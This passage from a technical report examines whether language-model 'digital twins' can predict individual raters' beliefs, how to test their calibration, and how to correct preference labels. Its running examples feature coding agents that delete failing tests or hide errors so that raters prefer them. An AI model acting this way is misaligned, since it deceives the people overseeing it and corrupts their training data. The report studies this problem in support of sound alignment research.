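| The computer restarted | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 0, 10 | 0 |
| Correlation across events | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | |

For each rater, the predictions rise and fall with the answers, but a predictor needs only common sense to get this right, because everyone thinks the drivers probably installed and the computer probably didn't restart. Within each row, the predictions don't show which rater gave the higher answer. Every prediction is off by 10 points, so the predictor's accuracy is 90%, but predicting each event's average answer for all three raters would score 93%.

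A developer who wants to distinguish a trusting rater from a suspicious one needs a high correlation between predicted and actual answers across raters. Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for personality traits, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that Park's team calculated it across questions for each person, rather than across people.

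Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the Twin-2K-500 data, using newer models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. The correlations across one person's questions were medium to large. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

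It helps to translate these correlations into how often a predictor ranks two people correctly. If answers and predictions both follow bell curves and correlate at r, the chance that the person with the higher prediction really gave the higher answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.30 this is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on topics from sharing misinformation to hiring algorithms, and 1,784 took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and compared each person's answers with those of their twin, which this time ran on GPT-4.1. They also tried giving the model only 14 demographic facts about each person, or no information about them.

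| What the predictor knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full survey made almost no difference to accuracy. It helped more with the correlation, but 0.197 still means ranking two people correctly only about 56% of the time. (With no personal information the correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

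Accuracy can barely change while the correlation improves a great deal. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full survey raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who answer 2 and 4. If their twins answer 3 and 3, each is off by one. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but the order is right. A belief predictor could learn which raters are more suspicious while misjudging how suspicious each one is.

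Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers. One is that the twins were too much alike, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.252 from the real person's, but by only 0.175 from the answer the same model gave with no information about the person.

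They also found stereotyping, in that the twins' answers were closest of all (0.132 away) to those of a model that had only the demographic facts. Giving the model hundreds of further answers therefore changed its predictions fairly little. They report what they call representation bias, with higher accuracy for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance.

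The twins' ideological biases included a more favorable view of technology. For example, they rated hiring algorithms as more acceptable and online targeting as less intrusive than the people they represented did. A belief predictor with the same bias might underestimate how suspicious raters are of an AI agent, though this is untested.

Hyper-rationality is probably the most serious distortion for predicting raters' beliefs. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to give it. Toubia and colleagues had also found this when they asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54. They also asked about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of patients. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. If a rater misses a bug that the model can detect, the rater's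 twin may well report it.

Some of the weakness may lie in the profiles. Peng and colleagues gave the same survey answers to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and trained it on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29, which suggests that even a better language model could extract only limited information from these profiles. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, so they are useful when a developer has no data on a question.

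Noise in people's answers also limits how well predictions can correlate with them. If answers correlate at 0.5 with the same people's answers two weeks later, predictions that exactly matched each person's typical answer would correlate with their actual answers at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

### Twelve experiments with the averages removed

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether digital twins could replace some of a study's participants. They reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two groups who saw different versions of a question. In the framing experiment, one group read about possible gains and the other about possible losses, and people who read about losses were more willing to take a risk.

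An ordinary correlation would be misleading here. If the wording shifts people and twins in the same direction, their answers will correlate even when the twins contain no information about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a residualized correlation:

ρ = Corr( Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T] )

Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the version they saw. E[Y | T] is the average answer among people who saw that version, so subtracting it gives how far each person's answer was above or below their group's average. Applied to agent logs, this would remove the effect of raters worrying more when they see an error message than when they don't, and would measure whether the predictor can tell who worries most among raters who saw the same log.

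The table gives each effect as the difference between the two versions, divided by the typical spread of answers within a version. The second column shows whether people in each experiment had to give a belief about what is true, an attitude or a choice.

| Experiment | Answer | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Residualized correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportion dominance | Attitude | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |
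| Myside bias | Attitude | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Less is more | Attitude | 0.74 | −0.24 | 0.078 |
| Buying and selling prices | Choice | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| Base rate | Belief | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.033 |
| Linda | Belief | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.031 |
| Outcome bias | Attitude | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.025 |
| Absolute and relative savings | Choice | 0.97 | 2.22 | 0.009 |
| Framing | Choice | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
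| Allais | Choice | 0.53 | None | None |
| Sunk cost | Choice | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Anchoring | Belief | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |

The median correlation is 0.028, at which a twin would rank two people correctly 51% of the time. Ten of the 12 correlations are below 0.10. In the Allais experiment, a choice between lotteries, every twin gave the same answer, so the correlation is undefined.

Twins can reproduce an average effect without predicting individuals' answers, and vice versa. In the framing experiment, the wording had a similar average effect on twins and people, but the correlation between twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was 0.003. In the proportion dominance experiment, this correlation was the highest of all the experiments, but the twins' average effect was in the opposite direction from people's.

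The three belief experiments come closest to a belief predictor's task, and all three correlations are near zero. People estimated how likely it was that a described man was an engineer and that a woman named Linda was a bank teller, and they estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood. But a personality survey has little obvious bearing on short puzzles like these. On one of the two anchoring questions, almost all the twins gave the same correct answer, which left little variation to correlate. The results are a reason for caution about using general profiles to predict beliefs, but they don't rule out predicting beliefs from more relevant information.

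Wang and colleagues also calculated how much such correlations could help a researcher running a study. Combining real answers with an unlimited number of twin predictions can reduce the variance of the estimated average by at most about ρ², where ρ is the correlation. For the best of the 12 experiments, that is under 7%. Making up for missing a tenth of the planned participants requires ρ² to exceed 0.1, which means a correlation of at least 0.316. None of the experiments reached that level, and adding twin predictions never made up the shortfall in 500 simulated attempts per experiment.

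### What partisans think the other side thinks

To give the twins a better chance, Wang and colleagues used a survey in which a person's party was directly relevant to the answers, unlike in most of the earlier puzzles. Moore-Berg and colleagues had published the survey, of 1,056 American partisans, in 2020. Democrats and Republicans rated how warmly they felt toward each party and how evolved and civilized they considered its members, then guessed how the other side would answer. Each side thought the other was about twice as negative as it really was.

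The models had to predict each person's ratings and guesses. Wang and colleagues used these to calculate four gaps between how negative one party thought the other was and how negative the other actually was. In people's real answers, the gaps ranged from 24 to 38 points.

| Model | Residualized correlation | Average error on the gaps, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 | 44.8 |
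| GPT-5.4 | 0.222 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.195 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.187 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 80.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.111 | 69.4 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation, 0.222, which corresponds to ranking two people correctly 57% of the time. That is much better than the typical result in the 12 experiments, but only slightly better than a coin toss. The correlations cover attitudes as well as beliefs, because each gap compares one party's guesses with the other party's own feelings.

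Wang and colleagues then used real answers to correct the predictions. They calculated the difference between the real gap and a model's predicted gap in a sample of survey respondents, and added it to the model's predictions for partisans in the Twin-2K-500 group. GPT-5.4's predictions for that group were 26.5 points away from the original survey's results on average. A correction based on 25 people's answers cut this to 14.5 points, and one based on 500 people's answers cut it to 3.7. Nobody asked the Twin-2K-500 group these questions, so the figures only measure agreement with the original survey, and the accuracy for the new group is unknown.

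The correction added little precision, because it shifts every prediction by the same amount c, and

Corr(Y, Ŷ + c) = Corr(Y, Ŷ)

Suppose three raters put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, 50% and 80%, and a predictor estimates 70% for each of them. Their answers average 50%, so the correction subtracts 20 points from each estimate. The average is now right, but all three raters still get the same estimate, which is 30 points off for both the trusting rater and the suspicious one. When Zhang and Ma corrected the average for each question in a personality test, they likewise removed most of the difference in average scores but barely changed the correlations across people.

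A developer can use other people's answers to learn that a predictor overestimates suspicion in general, but needs a rater's own answers to learn that it overestimates that rater's suspicion. This is why past labels predicted annotators' labels better than demographics did.

### Reasons for more optimism

Newer models have improved, though more at reproducing group patterns than at telling people apart. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while the other models reproduced five to seven. In the partisan test, average error and correlation both improved from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, but between the two Qwen versions the error fell and the correlation got slightly worse. Peng and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down. None of these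 studies tested the strongest models now available.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The study measured choices rather than beliefs, and this result doesn't require knowing anything about the individual, because a model that always picks the more popular life will match people more often than they match one another. A steady guess can beat the test-retest ceiling for the same reason.

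Fine-tuning on human behavior has had mixed results. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The training improved its predictions for new people and new tasks. But when Peng and colleagues built digital twins from Centaur, they did worse than twins built from GPT, perhaps because Llama is a weaker model or the prompts were in an unfamiliar format. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 examples and got 69.6% accuracy, compared with 71.7% without fine-tuning.

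*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes Anacreon, a system that groups people whose public writing is similar and trains a separate set of add-on weights for each group, rather than using one model for everybody or one for each person. Dahiya calls this a mixture of minds. Of 420 trained groups, 400 were good enough to keep. On rating-scale questions about merchants who take card payments in person, the typical group scored 0.775. An AI model extracted the test questions and their answers from the merchants' own writing. Semilattice, the company behind the system, sells such simulations.

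The 0.775 isn't evidence that the system tells individuals apart better than other twins do, because random answers scored 0.629 on the same kind of accuracy in Peng and colleagues' studies, and the questions were different. The design may still suit raters, since a developer could group people who tend to miss the same things and would then need less data from each. However, training worked poorly for groups whose members contradicted one another, and raters who share a writing style may not share misreadings.

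Kinzinger and Hartmann report the best evidence that twins can distinguish people. They built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone, and tested them on 183 questions left out of the prompt. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, and the highest correlation across people was 0.590. That correlation is three times Peng and colleagues' figure and high enough to rank two people correctly about 70% of the time. Predictions were more accurate when the model was given people's raw answers than when it was given a written summary of each person.

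The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household purchases, so the prompt often contains answers closely related to the one the model has to predict. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. Having related answers in the prompt probably explains much of the difference in results, although the two studies also used different models and populations. Zhang and Ma's results support that explanation. When they predicted answers to a personality test, a small set of related answers worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, and demographic facts alone worked much worse.

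A rater's beliefs about what happened in other agent logs are likely to be more useful to a belief predictor than the rater's life story. If a belief questionnaire takes five minutes, a developer could collect 24 of them in the two hours Park and colleagues spent on one interview.

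## Testing whether predicted beliefs are calibrated

A developer who has collected belief questionnaires can put some of them in the predictor's prompt and use the rest to test it. Because the predictor outputs probabilities, the test should check its calibration as well as its accuracy. A calibrated predictor's probabilities match how often raters held the predicted beliefs. For example, raters should have held about 80% of the beliefs to which it gave a probability of 80%.

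### Two calibrated predictors

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between raters. Suppose 100 raters read a coding agent's report that it has fixed a bug. The agent did fix it, and 80 raters believe so, while the other 20 think it deleted the failing test. Predictor A gives every rater an 80% chance of believing the bug was fixed. Predictor B gives 96% to 75 raters, of whom 72 believe it, and 32% to the other 25, of whom 8 do. Both predictors' probabilities match the share of raters who believe the bug was fixed, but only B identifies which raters are more likely to doubt it.

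The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the rater held the belief and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a predictor that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Predictor A is off by 0.2 for 80 raters and by 0.8 for 20, so it scores (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. The same calculation gives predictor B a score of 0.083.

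Now add Predictor C, which sorts the raters into the same two groups as B but overconfidently gives them 99% and 5%.

| Predictor | Probabilities | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% for everyone | 0.160 | 0 |
| B | 96% for 75 raters, 32% for 25 | 0.083 | 0 |
| C | 99% for 75 raters, 5% for 25 | 0.102 | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error measures only calibration. It groups predictions with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of predictions that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. C is off by 3 points in the large group and 27 in the small one, so its expected calibration error is 0.09. C still has a better Brier score than A, because telling raters apart improves the score more here than perfect calibration does.

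All 100 raters read the same report, so B's better score comes from telling the raters apart, not the reports.

### Running the test

Before training or adjusting the predictor, the developer sets aside some raters and, separately, some episodes. A predictor tested on raters from its training data may do well only because it has learned their habits. If it was also trained on other people's answers about an episode, it may just repeat the most common one.

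Researchers tend to hold out either raters or episodes, but not both. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half. For each test rater, the model received some of the person's ratings and predicted the rest. But in two of the six datasets, everyone had rated the same items, so the training data included other people's ratings of the test items. Li and colleagues split their data by question instead. Holding out both leaves few records for testing. If a developer holds out a fifth of the raters and a fifth of the episodes, only about 4% of the records involve both a new rater and a new episode.

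Next, the developer needs a baseline to compare the predictor with. The base-rate baseline gives every rater the average answer, as Predictor A does. It also helps to run the same model without any information about the rater, as Sorensen and colleagues did, because the difference in score measures how much the rater's record contributes.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, show why these comparisons matter. They had GPT-4 and three open-weight models read people's Facebook posts and answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. The models were more accurate for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, the models' answers often stayed close to central values, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate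 at the other.

The developer then scores the held-out predictions, which takes a lot of data. In the small group above, 8 of 25 raters (32%) held the belief, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 50%. Estimating the rate to within 5 points takes about 330 independent cases, and several answers from one rater are not independent.

Finally, the developer looks at the raters who were wrong about the episode, because correcting their preference data matters most. In the example, these are the 20 who thought the agent had deleted the test. Predictor A gave each of them a 20% chance of holding that belief, while B gave them 58% on average.

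However, these cases can't show which predictor is best. The overconfident Predictor C averages 81% on them, so it looks better than B even though its overall score is worse. Choosing cases by what the rater turned out to believe favors any predictor that overestimates how often raters are mistaken. A fairer check includes all the raters on episodes the developer chose in advance for being misleading, such as those with planted defects.

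### When the predictor sees the label

Although a label is evidence about what the rater believed, including it in the predictor's input means the predictor can infer a belief that makes the label look reasonable. To do so, it has to assume the values that training is meant to learn.

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, and the deletion appears in a log line that is easy to miss. The rater prefers this episode to one in which the agent admits that a test still fails. Before seeing the label, the predictor assigns a 50% probability to the rater having noticed the deletion and 50% to the rater having taken the result for a real fix. It assumes that raters value a fix at 5, an admitted failure at 0 and a deletion at −5. Under the standard choice model with β = 1, a rater who noticed the deletion would almost never choose this episode, so the predictor lowers the probability of noticing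 from 50% to less than 1%.

If this rater actually thinks the test was obsolete and values the deletion at 2.5, the correct probability is 48%. The predictor has treated a real preference as an oversight. Training then attributes the label to a fix that never happened, and the reward model doesn't learn that the rater approved of the deletion. If 100 raters knowingly approved of the deletion, the developer would conclude that nearly all of them had missed the line.

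*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports the same ambiguity in programs that infer preferences and false beliefs together from movements around a simple grid. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that inferring the wrong preferences may do no harm if the goal is only to imitate someone. A predictor that is given labels could therefore help reproduce a rater's choices even if it is wrong about both the rater's beliefs and values.

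The same problem affects attempts to reconstruct a rater's reasoning. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about each item and rate it several times, then kept the first reasoning whose rating matched the human's. Training on this reasoning made other models agree with human raters more often. But a matching rating is only weak evidence that the person reasoned the same way, and Zhang and colleagues had no record of the person's actual reasoning to compare with the model's.

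Beliefs and values can sometimes be separated. Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two simulated people who shared goals but disagreed about how their environment worked. But the simulated people followed the assumed choice model exactly, and they disagreed about what would happen next rather than about what they had just seen.

A developer who has recorded raters' beliefs can test whether the label helps by running the predictor with and without it on the same held-out cases. A predictor that uses the label correctly should get a better Brier score with it, on average. If the score gets worse, the predictor is probably making wrong assumptions about raters' values. The most informative cases are those where the rater noticed something the developer considers objectionable and preferred the episode anyway. In the example, the predictor gave such a rater's actual belief a 50%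 chance without the label and less than 1% with it.

Li and colleagues trained a model to learn from people's choices without rewarding it for producing beliefs that merely justify those choices. During training, the model wrote some of its lists of possible beliefs after seeing a few people's choices, but they scored each list on other people's choices. In a test on artificial raters who followed known rules, this cut the error in predicting the choices of raters with the rarest rule from 0.116 to 0.018, where zero is a perfect match. A developer could similarly show the predictor a rater's labels on other episodes and withhold the label on the episode in question, which is safer when there are no recorded beliefs to check the predictions against.

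### Evidence on individual people

No study appears to have used beliefs recorded at labeling time, so the closest evidence on calibration for individuals comes from a Luxembourg news site. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict whether a user would like or dislike a comment, given 3 to 71 of that user's earlier reactions. They tested the models on 783 users not seen in training and took the probabilities directly from the models' next-word predictions. The baseline was the share of the user's earlier reactions that were likes.

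| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 | 66% | 65% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.188 | 0.009 | 73% | 64% |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

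Without fine-tuning, both models did worse than the baseline and would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The larger model was more accurate but less well calibrated, and it was nearly as confident when wrong as when right. Fine-tuning on other users' reactions fixed most of these problems.

The baseline, which uses only each person's own short history, is weaker than it looks because it predicts another like with certainty after three in a row. Users liked 61% of comments overall, so always predicting a 61% chance of a like would score better, at about 0.238. The fine-tuned models clearly beat both baselines. A developer should include both, especially when raters have few past answers.

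These models are small, and most of the comments were in Luxembourgish, which may explain some of the failures before fine-tuning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 68.7% accuracy without fine-tuning, but Google's interface did not provide its next-word probabilities, so Schwager and colleagues could not check its calibration.

Sorensen and colleagues also found good calibration after fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model to predict individual ratings on tasks such as judging toxicity and moral questions. They made only one pass through the training data because repeated passes can harm calibration. Both studies suggest that fine-tuning on other people's answers can produce trustworthy probabilities for a new person. But the models predicted reactions, opinions and ratings, and training a belief predictor the same way would require thousands of recorded beliefs.

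An untrained model's confidence can still be somewhat informative. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes digital twins that answered survey questions for crowd workers when their confidence exceeded 75%. On a seven-point scale, those answers were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.22 for all answers. This doesn't establish calibration, which would require checking, for example, how often answers given with 80% confidence are right.

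### Stated probabilities and sampled answers

A developer can get a probability from a language model by asking it to state one, by reading its next-word probabilities, or by asking for a single answer many times and counting. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) illustrates the options with a question about trust in vaccines. A model might state that 70% of a group trust them a lot, 20% somewhat, 5% not much and 5% not at all. If it instead picks one answer on each of five attempts, every estimate is a multiple of 20%.

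*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains a deeper problem with counting answers. A model that is 80% sure of an answer will be right most often if it always gives that answer. A developer who collected 100 answers would then see the same one every time and conclude that the model was certain. For the same reason, next-word probabilities may reflect which answer the model will give rather than how sure it is.

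Tests on opinion surveys mostly favor stated probabilities over next-word probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that next-word probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's opinions are. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that stated probabilities are closer to the spread of human opinion, while next-word probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. A model predicting whether a rater believed an agent hid an error has to set aside its own answer to that question.

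*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) also found that stated probabilities worked substantially better for models trained to follow instructions. But these comparisons are about groups. For individuals, Schwager and colleagues got excellent calibration from next-word probabilities after fine-tuning, but they didn't test stated probabilities. A developer who can get both kinds of probability should score both on the held-out beliefs.

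### One rater and the whole population

A predictor can look calibrated across all raters while being miscalibrated for each one. For example, if one rater suspects a failure in 10% of episodes and another in 90%, a predictor that always gives a 50% chance of suspicion looks calibrated overall but is off by 40 percentage points for both. Schwager and colleagues' calibration error of 0.006 is small, but it pools all the users, so larger errors for particular people could cancel out.

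Checking calibration for one rater takes many answers from that person. If the predictor gives a belief an 80% probability in 25 episodes, the share in which the rater held it could differ from 80% by about 16 points by chance. Reducing that difference to 5 points takes about 250 questionnaires, or around 20 hours at five minutes each. Checking groups of raters with similar experience or similar past levels of suspicion is more practical, but it can hide errors within a group.

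How well a model predicts a population's behavior is a poor guide to how well it predicts an individual's. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on predicting people's survey answers, personality scores and moves in economic games. GPT-5.6 Sol came 4th at predicting individuals and 11th at predicting the spread of answers in the population. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, came 18th for individuals and 2nd for the population. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on human behavior, which improved the models' population predictions by 46–63% but their individual predictions by only 4–12%.

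Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on group-level predictions only. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every answer the same probability and 100 is a perfect match. Training models to follow instructions improved predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people disagreed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but this pattern may still matter. Raters are most likely to disagree about ambiguous logs, where a belief predictor would be most useful.

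Huang and colleagues also found that the leading general-purpose models' answers varied only 53–70% as much as people's. This is a problem for simulating a population, but not necessarily for predicting beliefs. For each of the 100 raters, Predictor A's best guess is that the rater believed in the fix. These guesses don't vary, yet its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Whenever a predictor is unsure, its best guesses should vary less than people's answers, as long as its probabilities reflect that uncertainty.

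Forcing simulated answers to vary as much as people's answers can make a simulation worse. Zhang and Ma adjusted digital twins' answers to a personality test to spread them out like people's answers, and this consistently lowered the correlations across people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated respondents matched each political party's average answers by design. When the researchers made the simpler simulated respondents answer as consistently as real people do, those in each party converged on the party's most common pattern of answers.

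### Recalibrating with a small human sample

Overconfidence is fairly easy to fix. From a sample of recorded beliefs, a developer could learn that raters hold the belief 96% of the time when Predictor C gives 99%, and 32% of the time when it gives 5%. Replacing C's probabilities with these rates turns it into Predictor B. This kind of correction can't turn Predictor A into B, because A gives every rater the same probability.

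Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested what a small sample can do, using a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They treated the answers of 74 people as known and predicted everyone else's. One method, rectification, corrects each claim's average with a weighted version of the adjustment that Wang and colleagues used:

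Corrected average = average answer in the sample + λ · (average prediction for everyone else − average prediction for the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely predictions followed real answers in the sample. With the simplest prompt, the predicted average rating of false claims was 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. The real average was 2.04, and rectification moved the estimate to 2.12. A better prompt gave an estimate within 0.02 of the real average, and rectification made it worse because the 74 people in the sample don't perfectly represent the rest. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares ways of dividing a limited number of human answers between training a model and correcting it.

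Rectification produces no predictions for individuals. To test individual predictions, Choi and colleagues measured how well each person told true claims from false ones and correlated this with the prediction. The highest correlation was 0.37, from a model fine-tuned on the 74 people. A correlation of that size ranks two people correctly about 62% of the time. Asking about one claim at a time raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.31 without any training, so a developer should probably ask for each belief separately too. The study is unusually relevant because it measured real beliefs, but they were about public claims, not something the person had just watched an AI system do.

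Any recalibration can also go out of date. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters the agent's latest behavior between rounds of training, so that their expectations keep up with it. A rater who has just watched the agent hide an error will interpret the next log that shows no errors differently, so the developer needs a new sample of recorded beliefs each time raters are shown new behavior.

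## Ways to correct preference data with predicted beliefs

A developer with a tested belief predictor can use its output in several ways. The simplest is to give less weight to labels from raters who probably misunderstood an episode. The developer can also allow for the chance that the rater would have chosen the opposite label if they had known all the facts. A third option is to keep the label but treat it as a judgment of what the rater believed happened in the episode.

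### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Ordinary training adjusts the returns to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as the fit gets worse. For one record, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the standard choice model gives to the rater's choice.

Reweighting multiplies each record's loss by w, the predicted probability that the rater understood both episodes:

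Loss = −Σ w · log p

A label with weight w = 0.5 counts half as much as one with w = 1, and setting w to 0 drops the label. The predictor only has to estimate whether the rater was mistaken, not what the rater believed. Weighting works well when mistakes are fairly rare in every kind of episode, because most labels for each kind are then right, and removing some wrong ones makes the correct majority clearer.

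Reweighting works badly when raters make the same mistake every time. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of episodes. In 200 pairs, one of the agents hid a failure, which fooled the rater into choosing the wrong episode. The other 800 pairs involve no hidden failure and are labeled correctly. A detector flags 70% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. If the developer drops every flagged pair, 60 wrong labels and 720 right ones remain. The share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 7.7%, but every remaining label on a pair with a hidden failure is still wrong.

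Every remaining label on a hidden failure is still wrong, despite the apparent big improvement. The training data contain 60 examples of raters preferring a hidden failure and none of the opposite. Giving these labels small weights doesn't solve this, because there are no correct labels on hidden failures to outweigh them. A detector that caught every mistake would leave no labels on hidden failures. The reward model might then score them low by generalizing from visible failures, but it would have no direct evidence of how much raters mind concealment.

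### Allowing for reversed labels

A developer can instead keep the doubtful labels and build the possibility of a reversal into the loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each record its own probability ε that the label is reversed:

Loss = −log( (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p) )

When ε is 0, this is the ordinary loss. At 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 it counts as evidence for the episode the rater rejected. The formula also limits the damage from labels that contradict the rest of the data. If the reward model gives a recorded choice only a 5% probability, ordinary training pushes toward that choice with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.12 when ε is 0.2.

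Earlier methods use one reversal rate for the whole dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for direct preference optimization (DPO) that subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels:

Loss = ( (1 − ε) · L(label) − ε · L(reversed label) ) / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary loss. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. A fixed rate of 20% would match the average across the thousand pairs but would be wrong for every pair, because the true rate is 100% for hidden failures and zero for the rest.

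*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers errors that are more systematic, such as those of an annotator who always prefers one model's answers regardless of quality. In its noise model, the chance of an error can depend on which of the two answers is better, but not on what the answers contain, which is what matters for hidden failures.

Xu and colleagues tested their loss by reversing up to 40% of the labels in two public preference datasets. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, correctly ranked pairs in the clean test data from one of these datasets.

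| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Fixed reversal rate | Separate rate for each record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The advantage at high reversal rates is large, and Xu and colleagues found a similar one with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy with 40% of labels reversed rose from 65.0% to 78.9%. Their method did better at 40% than at 10%, so small differences in the table probably mean little. The reversals in these tests were artificial. A formula based on features such as answer length chose which labels to reverse, and the method estimated the reversals from length. Raters' real misreadings would be harder to find. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their loss leads to the same result as clean data, but only if the reversal probabilities are correct.

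A belief predictor doesn't give those probabilities directly, because a rater can misread an episode and still choose correctly. Someone who misses a hidden CUDA failure will still prefer a working installation. To turn a predicted belief into a reversal probability, the developer has to know what the rater would have chosen if they had known the facts, which depends on the values the model is supposed to learn in training.

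Reversal also can't represent the full effect of a false belief. In the CUDA example, not knowing what the quiet log meant raised the chance that a rater preferred the hidden failure to the visible one from 27% to 88%. Reversing the informed rater's labels can raise it to 73% at most. If the developer assumes that every label is reversed, the best fit ranks the two failures correctly but makes the hidden one two points worse than the visible one, when it is really one point worse.

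For the thousand pairs, reversing the flagged labels is still better in one important respect than dropping them.

| What the developer does with flagged labels | Wrong labels overall | Right labels on hidden failures | Wrong labels on hidden failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps them | 20% | 0 | 200 |
| Drops them | 7.7% | 0 | 60 |
| Reverses them | 14% | 140 | 60 |

The overall share of wrong labels is nearly twice as high with reversal, because it makes 80 correct labels wrong. But after reversal, most labels are correct both for hidden failures and for everything else. A developer who chose a method by its overall error rate would pick the one that still teaches the reward model to prefer hidden failures.

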